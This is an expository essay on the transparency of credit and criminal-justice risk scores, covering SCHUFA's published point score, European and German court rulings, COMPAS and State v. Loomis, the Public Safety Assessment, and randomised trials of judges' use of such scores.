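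Regulation B requires lenders to give the actual reasons, whatever kind of model produced the score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator, told lenders in a 2022 circular that they could not excuse a vague notice by saying their model was too complex to explain. In a second circular in 2023, it warned them against ticking the nearest item on its sample form if that wasn't the true reason. Circulars are guidance that the bureau can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation. A lender that uses a neural network therefore still has to give reasons, and it usually produces them with a post-hoc method that may not be faithful to the model.

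### What European law requires

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts any decision, in credit or any other field, that a machine makes alone and that seriously affects someone. When the law allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for human review, give her side and contest the result. She also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

For years neither lenders nor credit agencies seemed responsible for explaining a credit score to a refused applicant. SCHUFA, the largest German credit agency, calculates scores and sells them to banks, phone companies and shops. When a refused customer asked for an explanation, the bank said the score came from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA said the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated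 decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. In that case, SCHUFA could owe the customer an explanation.

In February 2025, the court considered what the explanation must contain, in a case against the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Sending her a complex formula or algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The court suggested that the agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

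An agency can't refuse outright to explain a score by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Two months later, a German regional court set a demanding standard for the same right. According to the headnote to LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the explanation must cover which data affect a score, how, and with what weight, and trade secrecy doesn't excuse the agency from giving it.

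The court in Dun & Bradstreet objected to formulas that a customer can't follow. That objection doesn't apply to publishing a short point score, which is simple enough for her to follow. The score also gives her the kind of explanation the court suggested, because the points for each possible answer show exactly how different data would change the total.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets requirements such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027. SCHUFA says it uses no AI, so it may argue that the Act doesn't cover its score.

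### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the entire adult population of Germany. Until this year, these people could learn little about how it scored them. According to conference slides by Blasek (2025), a person who asked would get general information, a rough idea of the method (such as "logistic regression") and some scores, but would not learn which facts counted or how much.

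Consumers also saw a different score from the one banks saw. heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, a report on SCHUFA's plans before the change, counted more than 50 scores, including six for particular industries. SCHUFA showed consumers a "basic score", a weighted average that its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, conceded played no role in lenders' decisions.

In March 2026 SCHUFA replaced the six industry scores with a point score that runs from 100 to 999 and uses twelve criteria instead of about 100. SCHUFA calls it "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks" and says that people can add up the points themselves and that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time.

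To simplify the score, SCHUFA planned to change how the criteria worked as well as reduce their number. According to heise online, applying for one new credit card used to affect six factors, which also interacted. SCHUFA planned to remove most of the interactions and have an application affect two or three factors at most. It also favoured criteria for which risk only rises or only falls as the value increases. Under the old approach, a person could have up to five bank contracts without much effect on her score, and then lose points for the sixth.

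More recent data had improved the predictions, but SCHUFA then simplified the score by dropping facts that it found hard to explain, such as how many credit cards a person has. It expected the new score to have about the same predictive power as the old one. Giving up the improvement to make the score readable seems reasonable if the old accuracy was good enough.

One of the twelve criteria counts inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards over the past twelve months. SCHUFA publishes the points:

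| Inquiries and new contracts | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 117 |
| One | 82 |
| Two | 44 |
| Three or more | 0 |

Several within 28 days count as one, so that people can compare offers without losing points each time.

Suppose Fatma applies for a credit card on 2 March, opens a current account at another bank on 20 March and applies for a second card on 10 September. The two events in March are 18 days apart and count as one, so in October she has two events and gets 44 points. If she applies for and opens nothing else, the March events will be over a year old by the end of the following March and her points will rise to 82, then to 117 after September.

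Fatma can also use the table to plan. Another application in October would take 44 points off her score for this criterion, leaving it at zero, so a further one in December would not lower it. Her total might still change, because a new account or card can affect other criteria.

Suppose the September inquiry belongs to another woman with the same name. Fatma can see that the count should be one and that the mistake took 38 points off her score. Under the old system she might have noticed the wrong inquiry in her records, but she couldn't have worked out whether it mattered. The American applicant in the earlier example has a similar problem, because her notice could list "recent inquiries" as a reason without showing how many points she lost for them.

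Even with the published tables, applicants cannot always work out their score in advance. If Fatma makes inquiries on 1 March, 20 March and 10 April, her points depend on how the 28 days are counted. If they run from the first inquiry, the April one counts separately and she gets 44 points. If each inquiry starts a new 28-day period, all three count as one and she gets 82. SCHUFA does not specify which method applies in its explanation of the criterion. Fatma could find out by comparing her total with the tables, but only after making the inquiries.

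### What happened when people complained

Consumer advice centres started hearing from people about the new score almost immediately. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), examines cases that advisers recorded from March to May. Advisers record cases that strike them as unusual, and the federation warns that these cases can't show how common any problem is. They do show what people tried to do with the score and where they got stuck.

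Many complained that their rating had fallen from "excellent" or "very good" to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient", although their finances hadn't changed. One man said that SCHUFA had upgraded him under the old system and that his rating crashed under the new one a day later. The published points show how he got his new score, but to see why it was lower he would also need the old formula, which SCHUFA never published. This problem occurs once whenever an open model replaces a secret one.

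Others said they had asked which factors were responsible and received only general information. The federation doesn't record whether these people had tried SCHUFA's online tool, which is meant to show those factors. They may have missed an answer that was available, or they may have found the points and wanted to know the reasons behind them.

Correcting a wrong entry was harder than finding one. One man noticed that SCHUFA had the wrong figure for how long he had lived at his address. He said SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of registration and sent it in, and didn't tell him where the wrong figure had come from. An agency can't simply take people's word for facts that raise their scores, but he was being asked to pay to correct a mistake that, as far as he knew, someone else had made. Another man asked for information and a correction at the beginning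 of April and had heard nothing by 3 May, about when the GDPR's normal one-month deadline would have expired.

Several people objected to the criteria themselves. One customer complained that SCHUFA deducted points because he or she regularly compared prices and switched providers. Another, who had learned that moving house could lower a score, asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" A man with more than €300,000 available and no debts had a score of 695. SCHUFA's files don't include savings or income, so he couldn't have improved his score by showing his bank statement.

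Publication succeeded in letting these people understand the score well enough to object to it. When the weights were secret, nobody could have complained about losing points because a credit card was not old enough. But publishing the points gave them no way to change the criteria, and SCHUFA can answer such complaints with statistics. For instance, it says that people who apply for many cards and accounts in a year default more often. That may well be true, and a criterion can predict defaults even if it seems irrelevant, as with Canadian Tire's felt pads. However, the point table gives no default rates, so readers have to trust SCHUFA's claim.

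Better statistics wouldn't settle every objection either. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated ordinary features of being young as risks. Another consumer said he would need to have had a credit card for more than 15 years to do well on one criterion. If so, the 22-year-old would have needed a card by the age of seven. Young people as a group may default more often, and the criterion may help to predict this, but whether a careful young borrower should get a lower score because of it is a question of fairness, which SCHUFA decides when it chooses the criteria.

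Data protection rules bar credit agencies from counting a contract indefinitely once it has ended, so someone who closes an old account to avoid fees can lose the benefit of having had it for years. SCHUFA says it is working on this. Some consumers told advisers that they felt they had to choose banks and phone contracts with their score in mind. A readable score makes this kind of planning possible. Doing so for the inquiries criterion might be harmless, but a customer who stays with an expensive bank to protect her points pays higher fees as a result.

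### Scores that applicants don't see

Fatma's calculation helps her only if the bank uses the score she calculated. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA had been offering lenders a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), which summarises their findings, reports that lenders request it about 300 times a week. That is very few for an agency of this size, but a mortgage is the largest debt most people ever take on.

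The mortgage score uses different facts and weights from the published one, and SCHUFA plans further specialised scores, according to *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in the banking trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin. Some large customers can also buy extra information from a pool of 40 criteria, such as how many loans a person has or how much she owes on loans and leases.

SCHUFA denied breaking a promise. It said it had never announced that it would offer only one score, and that the new score was meant to replace the six industry scores by the end of 2028. The record partly supports this, since SCHUFA presented its plans under the slogan "One score for all" while making an exception for models built for individual customers. But a mortgage score that it offers to lenders in general doesn't fit that exception very well. An applicant who reads that individuals and companies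 see the same score could also easily assume that this includes mortgages.

IT Finanzmagazin, which had praised the new score in earlier articles, complains that SCHUFA promised transparency and then let people find out about the specialised scores from journalists. It doesn't object to specialised scores as such, and points out that a bank would be foolish to assess a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 consumer loan, since the length of the loan, the security and the borrower's other debts all matter. The federation of consumer organisations and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that people can't follow the specialised scores as they can the new one.

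A separate mortgage score could be just as readable as the standard one. SCHUFA could publish another set of tables, and a couple planning to buy a house could look up both. The need for different models is therefore a poor reason to keep one of them secret.

The long changeover creates a similar problem with ordinary loans. Banks have to test a new score and satisfy their supervisors before they rely on it, and Birkholz expected this to take two to three years. Until then, a customer may check her new score and then apply to a bank that still uses an old industry score.

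Even a bank that uses the new score combines it with other information, such as income, and sets its own threshold. If Fatma's total is 610 and a correction would raise it to 648, she still doesn't know whether the bank would have said yes at 648. German applicants can learn what every fact is worth in the score, but not what part the score played in the decision. In the United States, applicants learn which facts led to the decision without learning how much each one counted.

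### The rulings of October 2026

Four cases that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice centred on the connection between a score and a refusal. They began before the new score existed. In 2023 SCHUFA sent the claimants their stored data and tables of the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the tables included the estimated probability that the person would pay, as well as the types of data used and the risk of default for each. The claimants wanted to know how the scoring procedure worked, and the appeal court in Dresden had largely agreed with them.

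On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden judgments, at least in part, and sent all four cases back. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, draws on the court's press release to explain the result, which gave something to each side:

- People can demand the more detailed explanation only if a score was decisive for a decision that went against them, such as a refused loan.
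- To establish this, a person normally has to show only that the company received her score and that it made the adverse decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive.
- If a claimant does have the right to an explanation, what SCHUFA sent out in 2023 was not enough. The Dresden court has to decide what more SCHUFA must provide.

The presumption solves a problem the 2023 European ruling left open. Suppose a phone company receives Fatma's score on Monday and refuses her a contract on Wednesday. Without access to the company's files, she could hardly prove how much weight it gave the score. With the presumption, she only has to show the two dates. If SCHUFA wants to dispute the connection, it will presumably need evidence from the phone company, which can provide it much more easily than she can.

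The restriction to people who have already suffered a disadvantage is more controversial. In the guest commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but argues that the court has turned a right to information into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. Someone who is about to look for a flat can't demand to know how the score works until she has lost out on one.

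The restriction makes legal sense, because the GDPR links the right to an explanation to automated decisions, and it is hard to point to a decision if no company has relied on a score. It also fits Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor answers for something it has done. But Hubrig's objection is a good one in practice. A person who finds a wrong entry in January can correct it before she applies for a mortgage in June. If she gets an explanation only in July, somebody else may already have bought the house.

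The new score has made this less of a problem, because SCHUFA lets people see their points even if they haven't been refused anything. The ruling matters more for scores that an agency hasn't published. If a bank requested the mortgage score and then refused a couple a mortgage, they could use the presumption to ask for an explanation of the score. The presumption might not help them if the bank had bought only extra facts from the pool of 40 criteria and made its own calculation, because it concerns scores.

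### A duty to disclose the main influences

SCHUFA published the points voluntarily and could in principle have reversed that decision. Since 20 November 2026, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has set rules for scoring. Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*, writes that SCHUFA must now disclose what influences its score most. The provision also limits which data agencies may use, which publication alone could not do. People still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

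In June, before the provision took effect, vzbv listed questions that the new rules might not resolve. It asked whether they would reliably cover every external credit score, which matters a great deal to the couple refused a mortgage. It also asked how consumers would learn what effect a score had on a particular contract, and how lawmakers could prevent facts unrelated to payment from unfairly disadvantaging people.

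The federation also raised the need for a hardship procedure, in which somebody would consider a person's circumstances. The man with €300,000 and no debts could then show that he was able to pay. He can already check all twelve criteria, but confirming that SCHUFA added them up correctly would not help him if his objection is that they leave out his savings.

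## Criminal justice: whether published scores make courts answerable

In 2016 New York's parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. Rebecca Wexler described his case in a 2017 New York Times article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Rodríguez had found an answer on his COMPAS form that he said was wrong. But the company that owns COMPAS treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret, so he couldn't show what his score should have been, and nobody corrected it. When he went back to the board in 2017, he had to argue for release in spite of the score, and the board released him.

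If the points had been public, Rodríguez could have done the same calculation that Fatma did for her wrong credit inquiry. He might still have had trouble proving that the answer was wrong. Some COMPAS questions concern facts, such as past arrests, but one asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage "compared to others", which no court record can settle.

Secrecy also makes it hard to check the company's own account of its product. According to the COMPAS documentation, the score is a weighted sum in which each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested this on the Florida records in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. At any given age, people with no criminal history should have the lowest scores. If the documentation were right, those lowest scores would fall in a straight line with age,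 but the decline slowed as people got older. The researchers estimated that the score before rounding fell by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. They call this a conjecture, because only the company can confirm it. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, and couldn't tell whether someone had mistyped an entry or COMPAS was working as designed.

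### Mistakes on long and short forms

Mistakes like the one Rodríguez reported are likelier on long forms, as Rudin warned. At her assumed error rate of 1% per entry, and if mistakes are independent, then for a form with n entries,

probability of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Form | Entries | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Three-rule recidivism list | 3 | 3.0% |
| Public Safety Assessment (described below) | 9 | 8.6% |
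| COMPAS, by Rudin's lower count | 130 | 72.9% |

The 1% rate is assumed, not measured. Many mistakes on a long form do little harm because each answer has a small effect on the total, while a wrong age or conviction on a three-item form can easily reverse the prediction. But at that rate, a thousand long forms would contain about 1,300 mistakes and a thousand short ones about 30, so a mistake on a short form would have to be about 43 times as likely to change the outcome for the two forms to do equal harm.

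Mistakes still happen with short scoring forms. Rudin, Wang and Coker mention a mistake in a transparent scoring system that led to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail. Anyone with the man's file and the formula could have found the mistake beforehand, but evidently no one checked in time.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on secret risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked the car to a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part in it. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, rated him high-risk. The trial judge mentioned the rating when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

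Loomis argued that a defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. He also argued that COMPAS scored him as a member of a group instead of as an individual, and that it improperly used his sex as a factor.

The justices unanimously rejected all of Loomis's arguments. They reasoned that he could read the answers on his form and dispute any that were wrong, and that he still received an individualized sentence because the score was only one of several considerations. They also found that counting sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on it. The judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

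Rodríguez's experience shows what is wrong with the first of these reasons. He had read his answers and disputed one, as the court said Loomis could, but his challenge failed because he couldn't show that the answer affected his score.

The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely be supervised in the community. They also have to give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. Any pre-sentence report that includes one must carry a written warning, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reported. The court wanted judges to know that:

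- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors;
- the scores come from data about groups, so they can't identify a particular person who will offend;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS overrates the risk of minority defendants;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population;
- its makers designed it to help corrections officials after sentencing, not to help judges choose a sentence.

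A judge who reads these warnings learns to be careful, but not how to use the score. She is told that COMPAS may overstate the risk that minority defendants pose, but not whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or as a 4. The duty to give independent reasons is more useful, because an appeal court can check that she gave some. But a judge who was swayed by the score can usually find other reasons to write down, such as the defendant's record.

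Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had asked lawyers for both sides how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused to let the company behind COMPAS, now called equivant, submit a brief. The company announced the outcome under the title *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*.

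If the company published its formula, the warning about trade secrecy would become unnecessary, but the other four could still apply.

### A score with published points

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a published score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges deciding whether to release people after an arrest. It uses a person's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of being arrested again, and a flag for the risk of violence. It does not use race or sex. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation paid for the PSA's development and published the formula in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

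Suppose the police arrest Marcus, the 22-year-old with another man's offence on his record, for shoplifting while an earlier minor charge is still pending. His record shows two misdemeanour convictions, and the one that isn't his carried a 30-day jail sentence.

| Fact | Marcus | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | Yes | not used | 2 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 |
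| Prior conviction of any kind | Yes | 1 | not used |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | not used | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | not used | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | not used | 0 |
| Missed court in the past two years | No | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court before that | No | 0 | not used |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | Yes | not used | 2 |
| Total | | 2 | 8 |
| Score from 1 to 6 | | 3 | 5 |

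He gets only two of the four points needed for the violence flag. If he proves that one conviction belongs to somebody else, he still has a prior conviction, so he keeps the points for that. But he has never been to jail, so removing the wrong conviction lowers his total for a new arrest to 6 and his score from 5 to 4. Rodríguez needed this kind of calculation.

Marcus's score would also fall to 4 on his 23rd birthday. He could ask why that day should matter so much, and a defence lawyer could ask the same in any county that uses the PSA.

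Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which now supports the tool, requires every assessment report to show the person's result on all nine factors as well as the three scores. Its *PSA Requirements* (2022) also prohibits calculating the scores by hand, to avoid human error. That is sensible, but it doesn't correct wrong entries in the court records, which are the problem in Marcus's case.

Publication also lets outsiders test the tool on local cases. The developers used about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions, but the points may still not suit a particular county. The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* checks the points against that county's own defendants and examines whether they work differently by race and sex.

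What happens to Marcus depends on the jurisdiction and the judge as well as the published points. Each jurisdiction writes its own table for turning scores into recommendations, so a 3 and a 5 might mean regular check-ins in one county and cash bail in the next. Someone who objects to the bail may therefore have a complaint against the county officials who wrote the table rather than the PSA. The judge can also ignore the recommendation.

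### What judges did with the scores

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment, using its own tool at first and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from 2013. In a 2018 study, law professor Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the requirement began. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, with a larger effect for those rated low or moderate risk. But judges were soon "going back to their prior ways", and by the start of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson also found that the number of people who got out of jail had risen only slightly.

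A comparison over time can't fully separate the tool's effect from whatever else changed in Kentucky's courts. Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed researchers to run a randomised trial, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. For even-numbered cases only, the court official who decided on bail received a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. The trial ran from mid-2017 until the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each case for two years.

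The final results appeared in January 2024. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with Marcus's score of 5 for a new arrest, officials released 45% on a signature alone when they had the printout and 58% when they didn't. But the trial found no significant effect on new arrests (28% with the printout and 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

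Danser and colleagues give two probable reasons. The PSA didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail seemed to deter hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of people would offend or miss court if released on a signature but not if they had to post a small amount of bail. Among 1,000 people with a score of 5, the printout would cause 130 more to face bail. If 5% of those were deterred, only six or seven fewer people would offend or miss court, so no scoring formula, published or secret, could achieve much by changing bail decisions.

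The officials' departures from the recommendations weren't necessarily mistakes. To judge them, one would like to count two kinds of error: releasing someone who is arrested again, and demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because the person wasn't released on a signature. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to use the randomisation. The two groups should contain equal shares of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so if officials release more of them in one group, they must be demanding bail from fewer. This gives

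change in error rate = change in share released and arrested − change in share released and not arrested.

In the preliminary counts, officials without the printout released 705 of 943 people on a signature, and 211 of those released were arrested again. Officials with the printout released 705 of 948, and 202 were arrested again. The share released and arrested fell by about 1.1 percentage points and the share released and not arrested rose by about 0.7, so errors fell by a little under two points. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in a sample this size, but the sample is also too small to rule out a real improvement of several points. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the printout didn't significantly improve decisions, and that following the PSA automatically would tend to make them worse, mostly by demanding unnecessary bail.

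A trial of this kind could also understate the printout's effect. The same official saw the printout in some cases and not in others, and may have started to think about age and missed court dates the same way in both sets of cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to show that such habits can change a trial's estimates.

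A second trial, in four Utah counties, had a very different pattern. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often judges there departed from the tool's recommendation. The table compares these figures with the interim ones from Dane County.

| Share of all cases | Dane County, no printout | Dane County, printout | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool favoured release, judge required bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
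| Tool opposed release without bail, judge allowed it | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All departures | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

Dane County and Utah used the same published scoring formula. Officials in Dane County were usually more lenient than the recommendations, while judges in Utah were much harsher. Nobody could have predicted either pattern from the formula alone.

Utah's judges also set bail from the papers alone, without a hearing. Even if the printout clearly showed the wrong conviction, neither Marcus nor a lawyer could have pointed it out before the judge decided.

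These studies measure what happens when judges receive a score. None of them compares a published score with a secret one, and a secret score might have changed the judges' decisions just as much or as little. The studies are still evidence against the idea that a readable score will by itself make judges more consistent.

### Annual reviews of the federal prison tool

In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress required the Justice Department to create a risk assessment for federal prisoners, and to review, validate and publicly release it every year. The result was PATTERN, a point score that sorts people into four levels of risk. Prisoners can earn credits towards an earlier transfer out of prison by taking part in programmes, but they generally need to be in one of the two lowest levels to use them. *Tailoring to a mandate* (Hamilton et al., 2022) reports that the developers used the records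 of 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015 and made separate versions for men and women. The top of the form shows that the score takes sex into account, which Loomis had to infer about his own score.

The Department of Justice published PATTERN in July 2019 and asked for comments. *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), a report by the department, describes changes it made as a direct result, including dropping two items that critics considered unfair to Black prisoners: age at first arrest or conviction, and whether the person had reported to prison voluntarily. Someone held in jail before trial can't report voluntarily, so the second item could penalise people for being unable to afford bail. Outsiders saw this by reading the list, much as the German consumers did with SCHUFA's criteria, but here officials had asked for objections and acted on some of them.

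In January 2021 the department's research agency documented discrepancies in some of the measures used to build the score. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) explains that consultants and prison staff then corrected them. A prisoner could have added up his points correctly from the list without discovering the discrepancies, because they were in the data behind the points. Finding them took people with access to those data and a legal duty to check them.

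The same review tested the corrected version. It ranked people by risk fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.79. But some of its scores overpredicted new arrests among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners, while some of the scores for violence underpredicted them for Black prisoners. To use invented numbers, if 50% of white men with 40 points were arrested again but only 44% of Black men with the same score, the score would overstate the Black men's risk by six percentage points. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, so the true gap in offending could be larger or smaller.

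The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), includes figures on individual items by race and ethnic group. Readers can use these to examine which items contribute to a gap and to debate whether those items predict well enough to keep. This is a better record than most risk tools have, but most of it depends on the statute. If Congress had required only publication, the public could have criticised the items in 2019, but nobody would have had to retest them in the following years.

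### Who answers for the decision

This record supports much of the case made by people who favour published scores. Marcus can calculate the effect of a wrong conviction, which Rodríguez couldn't do. Researchers can test the PSA in a new county without reconstructing it from scattered results. Critics got two items removed from PATTERN within months. Short published models predict about as well as COMPAS, so courts gain little by accepting secrecy.

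Others take the same record as evidence that publication controls little. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that the ideal of transparency assumes people who can see inside a system will understand it and then be able to govern it. In their view, information changes nothing if those who receive it have no power to act. They also count the people and institutions that use the software as part of the system, and recommend examining them along with the algorithm. For a PSA score, that would mean looking beyond the published points to the clerk who enters the record, the county's table of recommendations, the judge, and the court that hears an appeal.

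*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reports that judges invoked scores selectively at bail hearings to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites a score of 5 when detaining one defendant but doesn't mention a score of 2 when detaining another is using the score to justify decisions she made on other grounds. A defence lawyer who can read the formula still has no remedy unless the judge must explain why she departed from it. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges varied widely in how they used risk assessments in sentencing, and that criminal justice lacks detailed rules on how courts should review such use.

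New York's parole system has a rule of this kind, and it works even though the score is secret. If the board refuses release despite a favourable COMPAS result, it must give an individual reason for departing from it. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) examined transcripts of parole interviews and found that commissioners do refuse people with low scores. In 90% of the sample, the board based its refusal at least partly on the original crime, which the prisoner can never change. But a refused prisoner can appeal. Adolfo Rodriguez, who is not the Rodriguez discussed earlier, argued that the board had ignored or departed from his COMPAS assessment. The New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021) shows that the appeals unit vacated the refusal. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, since the board had to justify itself to a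 body that could overturn its decision, and nobody needed to know the COMPAS formula.

Louisiana, by contrast, has removed the parole board's choice. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a "moderate risk"* (2025) describes a state law under which a risk score bars thousands of prisoners from a chance at parole. Calvin Alexander, more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences, had learned a trade, taken anger-management classes, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, but his "moderate" score made him ineligible. The board can't ignore the score the way Kentucky judges ignored theirs. But it also can't be asked to justify a decision it was not allowed to make, so Alexander has to complain to the legislators who passed the law.

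When a released person commits a serious crime, it can be even harder to hold anyone answerable. The PSA's points were already public when a New Jersey court released a man who was later accused of killing June Rodgers's son. She sued the foundation behind the PSA, but in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) a federal appeals court held that the PSA was not a "product" under the state's product-liability law, so she couldn't sue its makers as she might sue the manufacturer of faulty brakes. The PSA's supporters stress that it doesn't replace judges' discretion, but judges are generally immune from such suits.

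The score also can't be used to settle whether a court should hold a person's resemblance to others against him. In the Utah trial's group without the PSA, judges released some people without bail whom the tool would not have recommended for it. Within two years, 17.4% of them were arrested again, compared with 9.8% of the people whom both the judge and the tool favoured releasing. The first group's rate was nearly twice as high, yet more than four in five of its members were not arrested again. Judges had presumably picked the safer-looking people, so the rate for everyone the tool flagged may well be higher.

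Defenders of risk scores answer that every prediction about a stranger relies on experience with other people. A judge who distrusts young men with pending charges is also generalising, but from fewer cases and without writing down how much each factor counts. That is a good reason to prefer a published score to an unexplained hunch, but it doesn't justify treating Marcus's age as a reason to detain him.
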